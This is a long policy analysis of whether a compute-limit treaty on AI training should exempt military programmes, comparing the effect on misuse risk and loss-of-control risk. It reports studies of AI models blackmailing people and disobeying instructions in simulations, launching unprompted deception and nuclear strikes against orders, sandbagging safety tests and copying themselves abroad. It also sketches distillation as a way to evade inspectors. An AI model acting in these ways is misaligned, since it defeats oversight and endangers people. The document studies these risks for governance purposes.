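Secrecy limits how far an agency can take this. Intelligence services show each secret only to staff who need it, but a model trained on all of an agency's secrets might repeat any of them to anyone who asked. Aalok Mehta, who once led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, raised this problem in an interview summarised in Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models*. Fortune (2026) quotes Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst, as saying that with such an assistant, "Compartmentalization goes out the window". An agency could train a separate version for each group of analysts, which would take more training runs, but each could be small.

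By September the Pentagon was giving its staff what *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) calls military-tuned models. Tuning could mean further training, or only different instructions and settings. The Pentagon describes ChatGPT Mil, the military version of ChatGPT, as offering "a familiar commercial experience", which suggests that the differences are modest. *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that ChatGPT Mil handles only unclassified work and that its users' data will not go into training. The September models are therefore good evidence that the Pentagon adapts commercial products, but they do not show that the March plan has gone ahead. The Pentagon does have reasons to change a model's behaviour through training, since *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial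 Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that it requested "minimal refusal rates".

Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to China's People's Liberation Army had also adapted another developer's model, building a military chatbot called ChatBIT from a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama. The American company Meta had made Llama available for anyone to download, so the researchers did not need its help, and adapting the model took little computation.

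Whether more training of this kind would break a limit depends on how the treaty counts it. Suppose an agency starts from a model that a company trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP before the treaty, and adds 1% more. The addition is 5 × 10^24 FLOP, five times the limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues. An addition of 0.1% would be 5 × 10^23 FLOP, which is within the limit unless the treaty also counts the original run. So an agency with access to a very large pre-treaty model might get most of what it wanted without an exemption.

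The advantage would not last. If the computation needed for a given ability keeps falling by two-thirds a year, a new model trained with 10^24 FLOP will match today's 5 × 10^26 FLOP models in a little under six years. An agency that wanted to stay well ahead of civilian models after that would need a large training run of its own. If it started with a lawful civilian model of 10^24 FLOP and trained it up to 10^25, it would do nine-tenths of the computation itself and need nearly as many chips as if it had started from scratch.

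### Would armed forces fall behind without commercial models?

There is plenty of evidence that the American armed forces depend on commercial AI. The Pentagon's internal AI platform, which has 1.7 million users, offers Google's Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) describes a range of purchased products. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), senior NSA officials argued that weaknesses in the Pentagon's systems would be far harder to find and repair without Anthropic's Mythos.

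The dispute with Anthropic tested this dependence. When the Pentagon decided in early 2026 to stop using the company's models, it set out to buy others. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, expected it to take more than a month even to begin the transition. He said the department wanted several language models in "government-owned environments". Companies would still supply those models, and eWeek's *Pentagon Seeks Anthropic Alternatives Amid $200M Contract Dispute* names OpenAI's GPT and xAI's Grok as the candidates.

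Accounts differ on how well the switch went. In March, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, expected minimal disruption, according to Breaking Defense, and in September he told reporters that about 90% of the work had moved. But in late October, Toh and Mullins (2026) wrote in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* that it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement. Michael also told reporters that relying on one supplier had been a mistake, because that supplier might have fallen behind the others, and his remedy was to buy from several.

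One could argue from this that an exemption would be nearly worthless. A ministry that struggles to install a commercial model, or to swap one company's model for another's, is probably not ready to train its own, and a limit on companies would cut off the supply it depends on. One official told Vincent that a job which takes four hours on government systems takes 20 minutes at home with a paid Claude account. The Pentagon had good models by then, but staff could not connect them to their email or use them to build agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own.

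The argument is convincing while companies remain free to train. A ministry that builds its own model now has to compete with firms that spread the cost over millions of customers, so trying would usually be foolish. But if a treaty limited new civilian models to 10^24 FLOP, a ministry could train the country's most capable new model with a 10^25 FLOP run, which 10,000 chips could finish in a month. That model would still be much smaller than Grok 4, so the ministry might prefer to keep using old commercial models for a few years. It would fall behind only if rival armies trained larger models, and then it could turn to companies with idle chips and engineers.

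### What would move into defence work, and what might come back?

Suppose that a treaty limits civilian training but exempts defence work, including work by contractors. A company can still sell access to its old models, so it needs chips for inference. But much of its research computing loses its purpose, because the company can no longer use what it learns to train a larger model. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing in 2025 was split about evenly between inference and research, which suggests that about 870,000 H100-equivalents were available for research at the end of the year. Together, these chips could repeat a training run of Grok 4's size in about 17 days. A company in this position could rent out its research chips for inference, but a defence contract would let it keep both the chips and its research team working on large models.

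The government would have to pay much more than it does now. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, or 250 times the ceiling of one of the July 2025 contracts. A company could no longer recover that much from civilian customers. The US defence budget is around $1 trillion a year, so Washington could afford one programme on this scale if it cut other spending. Few other governments could, so an exemption formally open to every state would in practice favour the United States and perhaps China.

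Engineers would be harder to move into an exempt programme than chips. AI companies may fear a repeat of 2018, when a staff revolt led Google to give up Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage (Axios, *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma*, 2026). Many researchers at American laboratories are also foreign citizens, who cannot normally get a security clearance. But training a model on public text requires no access to secrets, so a ministry could leave the classified work to a small cleared team at the end. The programme would also be the only lawful place to work on the largest models. Some engineers would refuse on principle, but probably too few to stop a well-funded programme.

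A model trained for defence might later end up in civilian use. Most simply, the company could sell it to banks and hospitals once the contract ended. A treaty could forbid this with a rule like the one in the EU's AI Act, which exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Inspectors could also look for unusually capable products on the market.

Distillation would be harder to police. In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model on a larger model's answers, and the smaller model picks up some of the larger one's ability. Suppose a company trains a model with 10^26 FLOP for the army. It then has the model write millions of worked solutions to problems in chemistry or programming, which counts as inference, and uses them to train a civilian model with 9 × 10^23 FLOP. Inspectors who measured only the second training run would find it within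 the limit, although part of the civilian model's ability would come from a run a hundred times the limit. To detect this, they would have to know where the training data came from, and the company could refuse to tell them on grounds of military secrecy.

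## Why would an exemption harm a limit on loss of control more than a limit on misuse?

A military exemption would harm a limit on loss of control more than a limit on misuse because loss of control can start in any laboratory whose methods for controlling AI fail, however well guarded the laboratory is. Misuse requires someone who wants to cause mass harm and can get hold of the model, and a defence ministry employs few such people. How much more harm the exemption would do depends largely on whether different developers' methods would fail independently or together.

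### How each kind of disaster happens

A misuse disaster takes several steps. A developer trains a model that can give serious help with, say, a biological attack. Someone who wants to carry out such an attack gains access to the model, gets around its safeguards and turns its advice into a weapon. If any step fails, there is no attack. The small violent sect in the earlier example wants a model to explain why its virus will not grow. If only the army has a model good enough for this, the sect's half-trained biologist must get a security clearance, recruit somebody who has one, or steal the model. The exemption leaves a dangerous model in existence but keeps it away from nearly everyone who might misuse it.

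Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, asked in testimony to a Canadian parliamentary committee whether models that help discover drugs should be open-source if they might also help someone create a bioweapon more powerful than any before. In the testimony, recorded on openparliament.ca, he suggested a framework for knowing who has such capabilities. He treated loss of control as a related but separate worry.

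Loss of control can happen without an attacker if training leaves a capable model with an unintended goal and the developer's tests and safeguards fail, as in the earlier example of the model that copied itself abroad. An exemption lets this happen in a military laboratory. The vetting that helps a ministry identify engineers who might sell its secrets does not help it detect a model that is underperforming on safety tests.

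Barnett and Scher (2025) draw the same contrast in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, which compares possible futures for AI. In one, the US government runs a national project that races to build superintelligence while keeping the technology from terrorists and rival states. They rate the risk of misuse in this future as low and the risk of loss of control as high. They rate both risks as high under light regulation of companies, which is close to the current situation, and as low under an internationally coordinated halt.

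These judgements come from two MIRI researchers who favour a halt, and a national race to superintelligence is more extreme than most exempt programmes would be. Still, it makes sense that the two ratings for the national project differ, because tight security keeps terrorists out but doesn't make the project's engineers any better at shaping a model's goals.

### Does it matter who trains the model?

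Some opponents of exemptions argue that the developer's identity makes no difference. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, a Time article, Yudkowsky (2023) called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs with "no exceptions, including for governments or militaries". He argued that a technology this dangerous "can have no true owner", because it would kill everyone, including the people of the country that built it. He also thought that China would need to see that the United States was not seeking an advantage, which would be hard to believe if the American military kept training larger models.

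Scher and colleagues, who also work at MIRI, add that nobody, including regulators and international standards bodies, knows how to make advanced AI share human values. They conclude that anyone who built a superintelligence anywhere would threaten everyone. MIRI's *Summary* of their proposal describes superintelligence anywhere as a threat to the national security of every state, which is language a defence ministry might use.

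The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues binds governments as well as companies. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has survived a few more states acquiring the bomb, but they think an agreement on superintelligence could not survive even one such failure. They also expect humanity could probably recover from misuse, even on an unprecedented scale, but not from permanently losing control of AI. If they are right, a small remaining risk of losing control is harder to accept than an equally small risk of misuse.

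The draft would allow its technical body to authorise larger runs than it otherwise permits for purposes such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety evaluations. Yudkowsky said he might exempt AI trained solely for biology, if developers didn't train it on text from the internet and stopped training before it could talk or plan. These exceptions depend on what a model is for and how developers train it, so an army would have to meet the same conditions as a hospital.

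The case against exempting anyone depends on the assumption that no developer knows how to control a very capable model. If one did, governments might reasonably let it continue. But there is no obvious reason to expect that developer to be a defence ministry. A ministry would probably hire a company or copy published methods, so it would rely on much the same knowledge of how to control a model as everyone else.

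An exempt programme also has to advance far enough to create the danger. Scher and colleagues deliberately set their limit of 10^24 FLOP below the level they expect to be dangerous. Companies have already trained models with hundreds of times as much computation without losing control of them in the sense used here, so an exempt run of 10^25 FLOP would probably add little risk today. An exemption with a fixed ceiling would therefore be much safer at first than one without, but would become more dangerous each year as training methods improved.

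Even an exempt model that never escaped could make the limit harder to maintain. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that a model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, and that a state could probably never prove it had deleted every copy. Once a catastrophically dangerous model exists, inspectors must therefore watch how people use even small groups of chips. Barnett applies this to models that can speed up AI research too. If an army used one of those to find training methods that need less compute, it could become possible to build dangerous models below the limit.

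### What illustrative numbers show

The numbers below are illustrative, not estimates of real risks. They show how much protection would remain with an exemption if a training limit without exemptions removed the risk entirely.

Suppose that, without a limit, a million people can use a model that could help with a mass attack, and each has a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing a disaster with it. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63% a year. Under a limit with an exemption, only 5,000 cleared military users have such a model. Even if they are no more trustworthy than the public, their combined risk is only about 0.5% a year. But suppose there is also a 5% chance that the model leaks to everyone, which would return the risk to 63%. The total risk is then 0.05 × 63% + 0.95 × 0.5%, or about 3.6%, so even with the exemption, the limit removes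 about 94% of the risk.

Suppose that, without a limit, six companies and two military programmes would train very capable models, and each would have a 2% chance per year of losing control of one. If these failures are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − 0.98^8, or 14.9%. A limit that exempts the two military programmes would lower this to 1 − 0.98^2, or 4.0%, so it would still remove about 73% of the risk.

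Suppose instead that all eight developers depend on the same methods, and that there is a 10% chance that these methods fail on every sufficiently capable model, whoever trains it. The risk is 10% without a limit, and it is still 10% if a single exempt programme trains such a model. If the methods do fail, stopping the companies only delays the disaster until the exempt programme trains one.

A more realistic case would include both shared and independent risks. If there is a 10% chance of a shared flaw and each developer also has an independent 2% chance of failure, the total risk is 23.4% with eight developers and 13.6% with two.

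| Illustrative case | Risk without a limit | Risk with an exemption | Share of the limit's effect that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 63% | 3.6% | 94% |
| Loss of control, independent failures | 14.9% | 4.0% | 73% |
| Loss of control, shared flaw and independent failures | 23.4% | 13.6% | 42% |
| Loss of control, shared flaw only | 10% | 10% | 0% |

Misuse can also have a shared cause, but that cause doesn't weaken the limit in the same way. If there were only a 50% chance that the model's advice was good enough to help any attacker, the risk would halve both with and without the exemption, so the limit would still keep 94% of its effect. A model with a bad goal is already dangerous in an army's data centre, whereas advice that could help an attacker harms nobody until a person with bad intentions gets it.

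The 73% figure depends heavily on the number of developers. When the risks are small and independent, an exemption removes a share of the limit's effect roughly equal to the exempt programmes' share of all developers, here two out of eight. If only three developers could train such models and two were military, the limit would keep about 33% of its effect. An exemption that covered contractors could have a similar result. If four of the six companies continued under defence contracts, six of the eight developers would remain active, and the limit would keep only about 24% of its effect.

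These shares can also mislead. With the exemption, the remaining risks are almost the same, at 3.6% for misuse and 4.0% for independent losses of control. The limit on misuse does better by this measure mainly because the risk of misuse starts much higher.

A shared flaw also doesn't make an exempt programme more dangerous in itself. If each developer's total chance of failure stays at 2% but they all fail together, the risk is 2% however many of them there are, which is lower than the 4.0% from two independent military programmes. But a shared flaw does make it almost pointless to stop the companies while the army continues. The strong form of the claim, that an exemption would ruin a limit on loss of control and hardly affect a limit on misuse, is therefore true only if failures are mostly shared.

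Even a limit that only delayed development might be worth having. Scher and colleagues expect that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. The value of a delay depends on how quickly researchers learn to control more capable models. In the economic model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later level of ability to about 36% of its previous level. At that rate, a year's delay would reduce a 10% chance of shared failure to about 3.7%.

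Gan chose the rate to fit a hypothetical scenario, and it could be far too optimistic if researchers can learn to control very capable models only by building them. There would also be a delay only if the exempt programme were slower than the companies would have been. If the army hired their engineers and rented their chips, the delay might be short.

### Would developers' methods fail together?

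Different developers' models are likely to share at least some failures, because leading developers train similar kinds of model on much of the same public text and use similar post-training. Scher and colleagues argue that the weakness lies in the basic approach, because engineers cannot read a model's goals from its parameters or adjust those goals by hand. If so, even a careful developer could end up with a model whose goals it did not choose. The most likely kind of exempt programme, an army post-training a commercial model, would share even more with the companies. It would start with that model's parameters, including any flaw the company failed to notice.

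However, an unreliable method may not fail every time. Two developers can use different data, rewards and safety tests, and one may keep its model on an isolated network while the other connects it to the internet. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists ability, tendency and opportunity as separate conditions for a loss of control, and developers could differ on all of them. They could also make later failures less likely by learning from one another's near misses. A secret military programme could learn from accidents at companies, but companies might never hear about accidents in the programme.

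Most measurements so far concern wrong answers rather than loss of control. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared several hundred models on multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Coming from the same company raised a pair's agreement by only 2 to 7 percentage points. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even after adjusting for company and other shared features.

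*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also finds that models make more similar errors as they become more capable, especially if they are post-trained to follow instructions. This matters for loss of control because developers increasingly use one model to check another, and a checker with the same blind spots may miss the first model's mistakes. A treaty limit is meant to stop models more capable than today's, so if the trend continues, shared errors will matter more at the level where the limit applies.

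Newer evidence suggests that different models' failures overlap only partly. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested 38 models. They measured how similar two models were by compressing their answers to open-ended questions together, since texts with common patterns compress better. They then measured how often the two made the same mistakes on ten other tests, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is the maximum. The most similar pairs averaged 0.167, while the least similar averaged 0.086, which is about half as much shared failure but still above chance. Their measure discounts wrong answers that models in general tend to give, so it may understate flaws that nearly every model has.

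Forecasting seems to show much stronger overlap, though the evidence is weaker than it first appears. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions about future events, and suggests overlapping data, similar post-training and similar architecture as causes. But part of the correlation comes from measuring error as the gap between the forecast and the outcome. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any insight or blind spot.

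Computer programs are a closer comparison, because engineers have long hoped that separately written versions would fail independently. In a 1980s experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had programmers write the same program separately and found that many of the versions failed on the same inputs. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a repeat with 48 versions written by AI coding agents using 23 models, which also found substantial common failures. It cites another study, of twelve models and 224 problems, in which combining five programs by majority vote improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if their errors had been independent.

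None of these tests shows whether two developers would lose control of their models at the same time. A wrong answer usually reflects a lack of knowledge or skill, while loss of control also depends on what a model is inclined to do and what its surroundings let it do. Experiments on misbehaviour are more relevant. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises a test of 16 leading models in simulated scenarios where they could resort to blackmail. Blackmail rates reached 96%, and models often disobeyed direct instructions not to cause harm. Such behaviour is evidently not unique to one company's training.

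The same paper cites a follow-up study in which blackmail across ten models fell from about 39% to about 1% when the models could escalate a problem through a channel under outside control. A simple change by the operator prevented most of the misbehaviour, so a tendency that models share need not lead to disaster. But researchers found that remedy after they had seen the behaviour in a simulation, and Scher and colleagues worry about a flaw that developers would not notice until a model was too capable to stop.

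The evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports partly shared failure. The illustrative row in which the limit keeps 42% is therefore more plausible than the rows for purely independent or purely shared failure, although the 42% depends on invented inputs. An exemption would then weaken a limit on loss of control far more than a limit on misuse, but the limit would still do more than delay loss of control.

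### How rivalry could raise each programme's risk

The numbers so far are based on a fixed chance of failure for each developer. That chance could rise if governments see one another's exempt programmes and hurry to keep up, because their engineers would have less time to test a model or investigate a strange result. Barnett and Scher make this point about companies as well as states, and Katzke and Futerman also expect a race for superintelligence to increase the danger of losing control.

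The idea that competition discourages precautions goes back at least to a 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates. Each competitor can improve its chance of winning by taking fewer precautions, which encourages the others to do the same. The pressure depends partly on enmity, the model's term for how bad a competitor thinks a rival's victory would be compared with a disaster. Companies can survive coming second, but a general may regard a hostile state's victory as almost as bad as a disaster, so enmity could be stronger between armies than between companies.

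Gan uses an economic model to gauge how much racing could matter in the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, each laboratory decides how much of its computing to use for making models more capable. A disaster at any laboratory ruins all of them, but a laboratory that hurries gets the whole benefit of its head start.

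In Gan's main scenario, the risk of disaster is 75% when three laboratories race, 53% when two race, and 6% when a common rule slows all three. Going from three racers to two therefore achieves only about a third of the reduction that the common rule would. This suggests that a limit could lose much of its benefit if it left two exempt programmes to race each other.

These percentages come from a scenario that Gan describes as illustrative, in which the competitors are companies seeking a commercial prize. In the main version, Gan also assumes that two laboratories are together as dangerous as three working at the same speed, so all the improvement comes from slower research. Two other results bear on exempt programmes. When Gan makes every laboratory spend 25% of its computing on safety instead of 5%, the laboratories race faster, and the risk falls only from 75% to 54%. If the laboratories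 publish every finding immediately, the race stops, because nobody can get ahead. Military programmes would be secret, so they would be unlikely to end a race that way.

The longer a pause lasts, the more incentive a government exempt from it could have to train its own models before its rival pulls ahead. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that have agreed to pause, one of them initially six months behind. If the follower secretly resumes while the leader stays paused, it needs 12 months to catch up if it resumes at the start of the pause, but fewer than six if it resumes two years later, because both countries have kept adding chips. The model also suggests that slowing only one side can backfire, since two of the domestic rules it examines lower the leading country's own risk but raise the world's risk if the other country keeps racing.

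Experimental evidence that people behave this way is limited. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 participants played a simple race in pairs. In each round a player could develop safely and move one step, or unsafely and move one and a half steps for a larger immediate reward. Unsafe choices raised the player's own chance of a setback if they won or tied, up to 10%, 60% or 90%.

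Contrary to the hypotheses that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance, players behaved no more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. In an exploratory analysis, players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so, and tended to choose it when they were behind. The findings fit the fear about exempt programmes. But the risk fell only on the player who took it, and the players were online volunteers who did not answer to a parliament or have advice from intelligence services.

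Rivals who see a grave shared danger might slow down instead. Gan cites a two-company model by Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh in which the companies keep racing forever if the risk is low but not if it is high, though restraint is harder when capabilities are hidden. A limit on companies would also remove commercial competition, so two exempt programmes might each work more slowly than the eight original developers did. Whether an exemption makes matters worse overall depends on how serious the governments think the danger is and how much they know about each other's work.

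In the earlier illustrative example, eight independent developers, each with a 2% chance of failure, produced a total risk of 14.9% without the limit. If the two exempt programmes hurried and each had a 5% chance of failure, the risk with the exemption would be 9.8%, and the limit would keep about 35% of its effect instead of 73%. If each had about a 7.8% chance of failure, the limit would have no benefit. Misuse risk is less sensitive to the same pressure. If hurried security work doubled the chance of a leak to 10%, the risk would rise from 3.6% to 6.8%, and the limit would keep about 89% of its effect.

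Some supporters of a limit might want it to prevent one state from gaining military dominance, and an exemption would defeat that purpose. Keeping everyone else from using the model would not help, because the people with access would be the ones whose power the limit was meant to restrain. Better methods of control would not help either, because a model that did exactly what its commanders wanted would give them the greatest advantage. Barnett and Scher rate the risks of war and lasting authoritarian rule as high under an American national project, but as low and medium, respectively, under a coordinated halt. A limit with an exemption might still stop a company from becoming more powerful than its own government, but it would leave every army free to seek dominance over the others.

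## Does the difference hold if military programmes are careful, leak or do harm themselves?

If armed forces were more careful than companies, or if their models sometimes leaked, the difference would be smaller, but an exemption would probably still weaken a limit meant to prevent loss of control more than one meant to prevent misuse. The difference disappears if the limit is also meant to prevent misuse by the exempt states, because the exemption lets those states train the models they would use.

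### Are armed forces more careful than companies?

Armed forces have long experience with machines that could kill millions of people by accident. There has never been an accidental nuclear explosion, but there have been close calls. The US government has acknowledged 32 serious accidents with its nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980. In January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. One went through most of the steps towards detonation, and a government engineer later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented an explosion. American standards became much stricter, and since 1968 they have required that if an accident sets off a weapon's conventional explosive at one point, the chance of a nuclear explosion is no more than one in a million.

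Not every military is this careful. The US Navy says it has never had a reactor accident in thousands of reactor-years at sea. The Soviet navy had several, including an explosion during refuelling near Vladivostok in 1985 that killed ten people. Soviet officials kept the explosion secret, so for years engineers elsewhere could not learn from it. An exemption open to every state would cover militaries with either kind of safety record.

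Nuclear safety is also easier than AI safety in one respect, because engineers know what makes a bomb explode and a bomb does not behave differently when tested. Nobody yet knows how to be sure of a very capable model's goals, so a careful military laboratory could guard only against the failures it knew how to look for.

In the illustrative model, if extra care cut each of the two military programmes' chance of failure from 2% to 0.5% a year, and failures were independent, a limit that exempted those programmes would keep about 92% of its effect on loss of control, almost as much as the 94% for misuse. But if there were also a 10% chance of a flaw common to every developer's methods, the same extra care would raise the share of the effect on loss of control that the limit kept only from 42% to 48%.

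Security clearances do little about either kind of failure, because they screen only for people who might betray secrets. Isolated networks are more useful, because a model with no route to the internet has less opportunity to copy itself abroad. Few companies could isolate their models this way, since their customers use them online.

Isolation can fail, though. In 2008 a malicious program called agent.btz reached the US military's classified networks from an infected flash drive, and the Pentagon took more than a year to remove it. A classified network also has many thousands of users, and a model that escaped its controls inside one would be close to systems far more important than a company's website.

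### Rules for weapons, and what they leave out

The Pentagon has formal rules for autonomous weapons that are in some ways stricter than anything an AI company faces. They date from November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The revised version of Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires three senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before formal development begins, and three to approve them again before the forces receive them. Some defensive systems that operators supervise, such as those that intercept incoming missiles, are exempt from this review. Developers must test weapons in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt, and trained operators must have a clear procedure for switching them off. If new algorithms take a weapon outside what the officials approved, it needs a new review.

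A similar rule for large models would be a serious safeguard, because someone senior would have to approve the training before it started. But the directive applies only to weapon systems, and it excludes cyber capabilities and unarmed platforms. A general-purpose model in training is not a weapon, and a model that breaks into computer networks would fall under the cyber exclusion.

It is unclear whether the directive covers even targeting software. Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue in CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* that people still take it to cover drones and munitions, although software increasingly decides what those weapons strike. They would extend it to any software agent that can select and engage targets without further human action. That would close a gap in the rules for battlefield software, but the directive would still not cover a model that escaped during training.

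The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, orders a new version of the directive within 90 days. It also covers much more than weapons, requiring all AI that national security agencies adopt to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, and tells agencies to prioritise research on these four qualities and develop standard tests. Agencies that fully met all four requirements would not lose control of their models, but the memorandum sets no point at which a programme must stop training if its engineers cannot meet them.

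Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the memorandum as a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed. In a letter to the defence secretary a week after the signing, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) questioned whether 90 days was long enough to analyse the risks of changing the weapons rules. He also warned that foreign adversaries might manipulate hastily fielded systems to cause friendly fire or civilian deaths. Such adversaries may have the backing of an intelligence service, which is unusual for a safety problem.

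One clause in the memorandum could make a loss of control harder to stop. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable an AI system that military or intelligence staff depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. This requirement is understandable after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. But if a company discovered that its newest model had been deceiving its testers, it could immediately withdraw the model from banks and hospitals, but would have to persuade the government to switch off the military's copies.

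Written rules also need people to enforce them. The Pentagon office that has overseen the responsible use of AI since 2022 had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to an audit by Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), described in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) cites officials who said that weapons and other AI projects do not always follow the department's own guidelines closely.

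Congress may strengthen the rules. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft defence bill that would put the weapons reviews into law and set up a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The draft would also make the Pentagon's operational testing office responsible for checking that autonomous weapons work as intended, but the article notes that the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

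### Secrecy and dangerous uses

AI companies sometimes let outside groups test their models and publish the results, but armed forces seldom do. After the 2023 revision of the weapons directive, a Pentagon spokesperson said the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Secrecy is not total, since GAO's auditors gained access and published their findings. But auditors can count vacant posts and missing documents much more easily than they can judge whether a model has a hidden goal, and the few researchers who might recognise one mostly work outside government.

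Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, expect military AI to have the same weaknesses as other AI. Both work at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, an American government laboratory. They describe simulations in which five commercial and open models played military or foreign policy decision-makers. All five tended to escalate, and most occasionally took violent or nuclear actions. In a later test of twelve newer models, the experimenters saw unprompted deception and nuclear strikes launched against a supervisor's orders. More capable reasoning did not solve the problem.

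No government is known to let a language model launch nuclear weapons, and the Senate's draft would forbid it, so the simulations are poor evidence of what would happen in a real crisis. They are better evidence that a military user cannot assume a model will follow orders just because it usually does.

Hacking is a more immediate concern. An agency that trains a model to break into foreign networks also gives it many of the skills it would need to escape from the agency's own network. A civilian developer can leave those skills out of training, but an intelligence agency may be training the model specifically to have them.

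It is hard to tell from this evidence whether the average military programme would be safer than the average company. American forces have a better record with physical hazards than the AI industry has had time to build. But their AI oversight in 2026 was understaffed and under orders to move quickly. A treaty should not assume that an exempt programme will be several times safer than a company unless inspectors or auditors can check.

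### Does a model that never refuses escape control?

The Pentagon's request to OpenAI for "minimal refusal rates" may suggest that the department is careless about control. Biddle found the phrase in an updated version of OpenAI's prototype contract, which the government released in a freedom-of-information lawsuit. Whether the clause ever took effect is disputed. Another document, which both sides signed on 6 February 2026, indicates that OpenAI agreed to that version. The Intercept had asked for final contracts only, and none of the released documents was labelled a draft.

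OpenAI says that the document was an early draft, that it rejected the wording, and that the signed contract does not contain it. A government lawyer told The Intercept that the released version was the signed one, then withdrew the statement hours later, after the reporters had contacted OpenAI. The documents are good evidence of the terms the Pentagon wanted, but they don't establish which terms it got.

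Refusing a request is different from escaping control. A commercial model that declines to explain how a bomb works is usually doing what its developer intended. A bomb-disposal team has good reason to want a version that answers, and that version could be entirely under control. A model with a hidden goal might also answer every question until it had a chance to act.

The two can still affect each other, because training that changes one kind of behaviour sometimes changes others. Jan Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that training a model to write insecure computer code without warning the user also made it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Training a model to refuse less may not have the same effect, but a military developer would need to test for it. A compliant model is also more useful to an intruder who takes over an officer's account.

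Refusals matter much more when authorised users try to cause harm deliberately. If an officer asks the model for help with an unlawful order, its refusal may be the only obstacle. Fewer refusals therefore mainly increase the risk of misuse.

### What happens when secret programmes leak?

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools from the NSA. The most damaging, EternalBlue, came out in April 2017 and exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. Microsoft had released a fix a month earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. In May, hackers used EternalBlue to spread WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded payment. It reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted at least 80 of the 236 National Health Service trusts in England.

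The following month, other hackers used EternalBlue in NotPetya, an attack that began in Ukraine and spread to companies worldwide, including the shipping firm Maersk. The White House estimated the damage at $10 billion. Nobody has publicly established how the Shadow Brokers got the tools.

The CIA knows how it lost its hacking tools. Joshua Schulte, a software engineer who had passed the agency's vetting, copied them from an isolated network and gave them to WikiLeaks, which began publishing the material in 2017. An internal review found that his unit had put building cyber weapons ahead of protecting them, and estimated that he could have taken as much as 34 terabytes of data.

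A model with a trillion parameters takes up one or two terabytes, so its size alone would not protect it from a similar thief. A leaked model would also be harder to deal with than a leaked hacking tool. Microsoft could patch the flaw that EternalBlue exploited, but no patch could make every stolen copy of a model harmless.

People with permission to use a model have already leaked parameters. In March 2023, someone posted the parameters of Meta's first LLaMA model online, about a week after Meta began offering them to approved researchers. In January 2024, an employee of a customer of the French company Mistral leaked an early version of a Mistral model. Neither model was dangerous, and neither leak required sophisticated hacking.

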